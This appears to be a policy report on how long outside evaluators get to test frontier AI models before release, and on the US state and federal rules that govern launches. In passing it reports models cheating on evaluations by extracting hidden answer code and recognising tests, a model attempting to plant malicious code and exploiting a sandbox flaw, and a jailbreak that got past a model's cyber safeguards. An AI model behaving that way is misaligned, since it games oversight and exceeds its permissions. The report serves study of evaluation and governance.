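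A longer report appeared in late June. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, and the company replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, according to Fortune (2025). Google may therefore have finished its tests on time and only reported them late, but people using the model had no way to check this for the first three weeks.

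### Days of access

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the access times that developers and evaluators had published, then spot-checked the results. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is close to what the Financial Times described. But it had longer with OpenAI's models later in 2025: 15 days for o3 and o4-mini, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

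Anthropic often gave evaluators less time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, had one week with the same model, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. It also had one week with Claude Opus 4.6.

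The table gives more detail on five of these models.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version tested | Left undone | Evaluator's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR, according to OpenAI | 15 days | Earlier versions | Analysis of internal reasoning, which detecting hidden abilities would probably require | Saw no significant catastrophic risk, but thought such tests gave only limited assurance |
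| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release | Pre-release version | Alignment and misuse | More confident because OpenAI had answered a checklist |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | An early version, then the final one | Alignment, misuse and most kinds of sabotage | Judged the risk low, but had only weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding its abilities |
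| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Anthropic | 3 working days | An early version | Dangers other than sabotage of safety research | Found no sabotage, but might have missed rare or well-hidden cases |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research, quoted by Anthropic | Less than 12 days | Two pre-release versions | Substantial further experiments | Gave no formal assessment |
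| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR (2026) | Not stated | The final version and one without safeguards | Most testing of alignment | Got no robust measurement of the model's abilities |

METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release. This is the only case here that matches the 20 business days the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example.

Even the number of days can overstate how much time evaluators had. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report on November 14 and published the final one on November 19. METR collected all the published results after the warning, except those that clearly concern the early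 version, so it had at most a week to collect them.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in the table of a model launched before an evaluator had finished. Apollo received a first version of the model on January 24 and a second on January 26. It found no egregious misbehavior, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behavior was weak evidence of how it would otherwise behave. Apollo expected that designing better experiments would take a long time and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, it warned that its work was not evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model. Anthropic launched the model on February 5.

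Apollo, an outside evaluator, said it needed more experiments to reach a conclusion, and Anthropic launched the model without them. Apollo didn't say that it had asked for a delay, and Anthropic had other evidence, including its own long assessment and the UK institute's tests. Anthropic had also prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, but didn't make it public until after the launch.

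### What more time can buy

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and try known tricks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. With more time they can also correct false alarms, so a longer review may help a developer whose model looks more dangerous than it is.

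Long reviews also have drawbacks. The developer needs staff to oversee them, and the launch may slip. The model may change so much during the review that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues treat time as one of three kinds of access, along with how deeply evaluators can look into the model and how much the developer tells them about it.

More time alone may not be enough for a reliable evaluation, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR's main measure of a model's ability is its "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating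 attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Seven months earlier, the choice between failure and success had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from about 2.7 hours to 3.8. METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. More days might have produced cleaner data. But METR worried that training might be teaching models to hide misbehavior better, and wrote that checking this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which evaluators don't traditionally get before a release.

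In published cases, extra time has sometimes mattered most for fixing problems and testing the fixes. SecureBio received the corrected versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after it first got access. With only a week of access, it would have found the weakened refusals but couldn't have tested the fix. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the UK institute's findings also led Anthropic to change its safeguards in 2025, after government researchers had tested its systems at several stages of development.

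General access to Mythos-level abilities took much longer, but Anthropic spent that time developing safeguards against misuse, so the wait is weak evidence about outside testing. No developer in these cases delayed a launch because an evaluator asked for more time.

### What access times leave out

A short review doesn't prove that anyone missed a danger. The developer's own staff may have tested the model for months, and an incremental update may need little outside work. Longer access doesn't guarantee a thorough review either, since an evaluator can have a model for a month and lack the staff to test it. As miclchen points out, an evaluator that gets access seven days before launch doesn't necessarily spend seven days testing.

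The published cases aren't a random sample either. Many models had outside evaluations of undisclosed length, and those may have been longer or shorter than the ones in the table. Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

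The access times therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the Financial Times. They show that several evaluators had days or a few weeks for work they described as incomplete, and that developers launched the models anyway. They don't show that testing time fell steadily or that developers released dangerous models.

### Who does the reviews

Giving evaluators more time helps only if enough of them are available. Sexton (2026) reported in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI had a budget of $15 million in August 2026. That is less than a third of the $50 million that Romney's bill would have authorized for a federal review office in 2024. Sexton considered CAISI's budget too small for systematic assessment of models and wanted Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, had also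 proposed this.

Sexton also described how, in June 2026, another company found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The company alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier evaluations, and the government ordered restrictions that suspended access to the model worldwide. Earlier reviewers might have missed the workaround even with more time, since a model's users vastly outnumber its testers. But the government acted on one company's report rather than a systematic evaluation, which Sexton blamed on a voluntary, underfunded process.

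METR, which accepts no payment from developers for evaluating their models, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to measure a model long after release or skip it entirely. It published six model evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025. By the fall of 2026 it had published two more, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

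A public evaluator may also get no time. Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. As Ticong notes, the institute had recently reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during cyber tests, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. Neither side has publicly explained why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1. Another outside partner tested Mythos 5.1 and saw it use a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

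### Can reviews be shorter without getting worse?

A developer could reply that days of access are a poor measure of how thorough a review is. Computers can run many tests at once, evaluators can start before training ends, and much of what they learned about the previous model may apply to the next one.

Automation helps most with behavior that is rare but easy to recognize. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, evaluators have a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. With enough computing power, the larger test needn't take any longer. Automation also saves reading time. METR used an AI monitor to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating, and it flagged 27. People reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed cheating in 14. On a set of known examples from other models, the monitor had caught 95% of the cheating.

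But running more tests doesn't help if the model recognizes them. When the UK institute showed Claude Opus 4.6 one test and one real conversation, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Fast automated tests can also be hard for people to check. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software evaluating it and to fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic didn't think this had created a significant risk, but warned that staff might accept code they didn't fully understand, and that a misaligned model could interfere with tests of its own abilities.

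The evidence on starting tests earlier is mixed. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to fit the final model. But it found that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one. Early tests can still prevent harm inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model's internal use. But evaluators also need some time with the version the developer plans to release, as the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed.

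Evaluators have already reused earlier results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist and AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with making its assessment of the model more reliable. Three months later, METR could treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5. It mainly checked that the new model followed the existing trend, then projected that trend forward. Even on aggressive assumptions, it expected OpenAI's models to stay below a time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months, a level it considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying.

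This saved work, but the conclusion depended on METR's assumption that there would be no major breakthrough and on answers from OpenAI that METR hadn't independently verified. The projection was also valid only for a limited time. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out about seven months later, METR could no longer measure a time horizon reliably. Reuse therefore works best for minor updates, but a developer can't always know in advance that an update is minor.

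METR has also tried separating reviews from launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long assessment of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to the models' raw reasoning. It ran a second exercise from August to October. In such reviews, evaluators can work without a launch deadline and examine models that the public may never get. But a developer that finishes a much stronger model a week after the exercise ends would still need a new review before releasing it.

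## 2025 and 2026: US bills and laws after the California veto

New York's legislature took up the idea Newsom had rejected in California. On June 12, 2025, both houses passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. The bill's text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

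Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human involvement. Damage caused by a hacker who directed a model step by step might therefore not have counted. As in SB 1047, the ban also applied to most of a developer's own use of its model.

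Like SB 1047, the bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Lapowsky explained in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that this clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would not have covered a company that had made only cheap distilled models.

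Under the RAISE Act, the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval to release a model. It would have had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and publish a safety protocol before deployment. If the attorney general disagreed with its judgment, she could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to stop the release. The final version of SB 1047 allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat. The RAISE Act had no such limit, so New York could have fined a developer for a reckless launch that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

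### How New York lost its release ban

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it. On December 9, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the RAISE Act back with its whole text crossed out and replaced with language almost identical to SB 53, the disclosure law California had passed that September. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed the release ban among the removed parts. Lapowsky noted that the new wording would let a developer release a model that had failed the developer's own safety tests.

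Hochul signed the original text on December 19, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the deal left out the ban. The amendment reached the legislature on January 6, 2026, passed its second chamber on March 11 and became law on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the entire article and replaced it with a new one.

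The act Hochul signed in December was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. New York may therefore have had a ban, on paper, on unreasonably risky releases for eight days, until the amendment moved the act's effective date to January 1, 2027.

The reason for the ban's removal is less clear than the date. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but neither that passage nor the longer one in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions the ban.

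Companies had been asking for a law closer to California's, and some of their allies spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political group, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the week of Hochul's rewrite. The group is funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that it had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions.

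Both sides raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reported fundraisers by the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and by Tech:NYC, an industry association. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000. Lapowsky's sources thought Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had wanted. Lobbying probably helped make SB 53 the starting point for the talks, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided what happened to this one clause.

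The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had removed. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new state office will oversee the law. However, the law defines critical safety incidents more narrowly than the original bill did. For instance, developers must now report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

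### What three states require at release

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same thresholds in its amendment, and Illinois used them in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

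A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased weights. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. None of the laws sets the thresholds or specifies which test results are good enough.

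The second document is a transparency report on the particular model. Any frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All three laws require the developer to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release. A system card that contains the information is enough, so a developer that already publishes a card on launch day may not need to change its schedule.

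"Release" here includes giving access to a few selected partners, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. It doesn't include the developer's own use. Large developers send summaries of any risk assessments of their own use to the state, normally every three months, so a model may already have been in use for weeks when officials hear of it.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a license, but officials have no power to reject a statement because of a model's dangers. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

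The office in New York can write regulations, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* suggests that the office might require developers to report or publish more information. Those rules would let the office ask for better evidence, but probably wouldn't let it make developers wait for its approval.

#### The audit in Illinois

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to a company from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that this is the first such requirement in the United States. Neither the bill that passed in New York in 2025 nor its amendment requires an annual audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine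 listed one among the state's requirements.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

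The auditor checks the company's compliance, not whether a new model is safe enough to launch. Suppose a developer skips a promised test and releases a model in March 2028. If the auditor starts work in January 2029 and reports in February, the public could learn of the missing test in March, a year after the launch. Knowing that an auditor would check could still discourage managers from skipping the test.

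TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected even to this. It complained that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Springfield Business Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic's policy team praised its combination of disclosure and independent verification, according to StateScoop.

### When a developer breaks its own framework

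All three laws make it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, although no official approves releases. If a developer has written that it won't release a model until outside experts have tried and failed to get the model's help with a biological weapon, releasing it without that test breaks the law. Before these laws, such a pledge depended on the company's reputation.

The penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois will have the same limits as New York. In each state, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework. The original RAISE Act expressly allowed court orders against violations, but the penalty sections of these three laws provide only for fines.

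If each state treated a premature release as one first violation, the fines would total at most $3 million, or about seven hours of sales for a hypothetical model that brings in $10 million a day. A company deterred only by fines would release that model today rather than wait until tomorrow. False statements can increase the fines, since a developer that breaks its framework and then claims to have followed it commits a second violation. A lawsuit would also embarrass the company in front of customers and investors, which may worry it more than the fines.

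A developer can avoid violating its framework by changing it first. It must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the laws don't require it to publish them before acting on the change. It could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The transparency report would still be due at release, and leaving out the change could make that report misleading.

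The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a specific promise like "We will not release the model until three named tests are complete" is easy to enforce, and a vague one like "we consider test results when making release decisions" is almost impossible to break. New York's requirement for detail may limit how vague companies can be.

Employees are the people most likely to notice when a company breaks a rule. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a violation, but New York's act doesn't, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

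### Bills in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would set up a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, which could include a model's code and weights. They couldn't deploy a model commercially without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

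A minimum daily fine is a much stronger threat than a maximum fine per violation. For the model earning $10 million a day, fines under the federal bill would reach the states' combined $3 million after three days and keep growing. But the bill only requires developers to participate before release, and a model doesn't have to pass. A developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still release the model, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The department would have about a year to propose a permanent system of oversight.

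Congress has not enacted this bill or the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward as a draft in June 2026. Bills that haven't passed by the end of the congressional term on January 3, 2027, will expire.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), an influential alternative from outside Congress, is a draft federal statute for developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. They would have to publish frameworks containing their own criteria for stopping training or release. This requirement is more definite than those in the state laws, which let a framework describe a decision process without saying when the company would stop. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the requirement and could seek court orders as well as fines.

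Ball rejected licensing because he considered the technology too new for prescriptive rules. Under his draft, companies that launch a model soon after enactment would have 120 days from the release to publish their frameworks. The draft would also block certain new state rules for three years, including requirements to disclose safety assessments.

The table shows what each text demands before a release and what became of it.

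| Bill or law | Condition on release | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm, with safeguards and a published protocol | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature replaced it in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | A transparency report by launch, and a filed disclosure statement | The developer | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
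| California's SB 53 | A transparency report by launch | The developer | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A transparency report by launch, and a filed disclosure statement | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance later | Filing starts in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Participation in federal testing | The Department of Energy chooses what to request, but no passing result is needed | Not enacted |
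| Ball's draft | The developer's own published criteria | The developer | A private proposal |

### Why disclosure survived and release bans didn't

Many companies were already doing what disclosure rules would require. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, though some published too little. A law could therefore make the practice more consistent without delaying any releases. A ban on unreasonable risk would have let a state challenge the release itself, and a company could have lost far more from such a challenge than from writing another report.

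It also avoided SB 1047's problem of how to determine whether a risk was unreasonable. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that New York's attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide. Courts would also have ruled on this, but a developer would have learned their view only after a lawsuit. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts expected Newsom to be more receptive to SB 53 because it replaced engineering mandates with disclosure.

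Vagueness can't fully explain the removal. Hochul could have asked for a clearer definition or a list of required tests, and the legislature had almost three months between her signature and its final vote on the amendment to write either. The sponsors accepted the removal because they preferred a weaker law to a veto. Bores told City & State that they had shown SB 53 was "merely a first step", not the limit of what a state could do.

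Once California had a law, developers could ask New York to match it for the sake of uniformity, without opposing regulation. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. On December 11, 2025, two days after Hochul's rewrite, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that an earlier draft of the order criticized SB 53 but the final version didn't. California's wording may therefore have looked safer to copy.

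The best argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators don't yet know which conditions to impose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting too long can leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules while the state checks what companies tell it. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its release.

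That argument depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. California must begin publishing annual summaries of safety incidents by January 1, 2027, New York a year later and Illinois a year after that. The summaries will combine and anonymize the incident data, so legislators may learn that something went wrong but not whether a longer review of a particular model would have caught it.

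## May to October 2026: The US government's 30-day review window

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, no state official can delay or block a model's release. In June 2026 the federal government forced one company to withdraw two models and got another to limit its launch, both without a new law from Congress.

This was a sharp turn for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of May 20 reported that it had also made deep cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reported that officials changed their minds because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed the intelligence community and the cybersecurity industry.

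OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. So an arrangement with Anthropic alone would not have solved the problem. In early May, Google and Microsoft agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, but the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

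### From 90 days to 30

The administration floated a compulsory review that month and then backed away from it, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. The draft order that companies saw around May 20 asked for a voluntary review. In the summary that Axios obtained, developers would share their models "at least 90 days before public release", which describes a minimum wait. The draft itself, which PPC Land (2026) quoted, said "up to 90 days" before release to "other trusted partners", which only limits the length of the government's head start.

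Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly objected to parts of the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Critics of the 90-day period worried that it would delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. Industry leaders had pressed for 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

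WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it couldn't put the matter off forever. Trump agreed on June 1, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed the next day. Little else in the text changed. Like the six months in the 2023 pause letter, the 30-day period seems to reflect what companies would tolerate, which may not match the time testing needs.

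### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 concerns models with "advanced cyber capabilities" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It apparently would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Since the tests are secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

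A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, although news reports often described the window as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure. Suppose a developer gives officials a model on March 1, lets power companies and banks use it from March 31, and opens it to everyone on April 30. The public has waited 60 days, although the government's window lasted only 30. The order sets no interval between the partner and public releases, so the developer could instead have opened the model to everyone on April 1.

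The order also doesn't create a time gate, because 30 days is a maximum. A developer could offer three days of access and still be doing what the text describes. It doesn't create a completion gate either, since the model doesn't have to pass any test. If officials are still testing on day 30, the developer can release the model without their permission. The arrangement is close to a notification duty, except that it is voluntary.

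The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The disclaimer only stops officials from using that section as authority for licensing. Another clause preserves the powers federal departments already have, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the testing but complained that Trump had dropped the same idea when he rescinded Biden's order.

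### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

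At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access anywhere in the world. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

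The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

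Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. It had warned on June 12 that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the test results are right, Anthropic's argument is strong, since every known safeguard has some narrow gap. But the public knows about the bypass mainly from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from calling it minor.

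The company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). That explanation leaves unclear what another developer's model would have to do. Some users soon complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

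Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score near the bottom for what it adds to existing tools. If both sides had shared such a scale in June, the government would at least have had to say which score it disputed.

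### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start with a restricted release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

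On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear how a company could qualify. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited release.

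Officials therefore knew about the model for about six weeks before the public got it, longer than the order's 30 days. But some of that time went to briefings and meetings, so an outsider can't tell how many days the testers had with the model.

CAISI's findings are not public. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company had experts and partners attack the safeguards during the limited preview, and then strengthened them. It also says the flagship version's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That figure doesn't include a comparison with GPT-5.6 as it stood on June 26, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards improved in the 13 days that followed. OpenAI had judged on June 26 that the model was below the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached the same conclusion on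 July 9.

### What the delays cost and what they fixed

Both cases show what happens when officials hold back a model without a published procedure. Neither tested the 30-day window, because the framework for using it didn't exist until August.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government involvement before launch | Weeks of testing Fable's safeguards | About a month of previews |
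| How officials intervened | An export-control directive, three days after launch | A request before launch |
| Who lost access | Everyone, though some US organizations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days | Everyone except about 20 approved companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days, for Fable | 13 days |
| Known problem | One bypass, which Anthropic considers minor | None made public |
| Known change | A classifier that blocks the bypass and more harmless requests | Stronger safeguards, with no figure for the effect of the delay |

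Neither company gave a figure for lost sales in its announcement. For the hypothetical model that earns $10 million a day, 19 days offline would cost $190 million. Limiting access to approved companies for 13 days would cost at most $130 million, since those companies could still pay to use the model.

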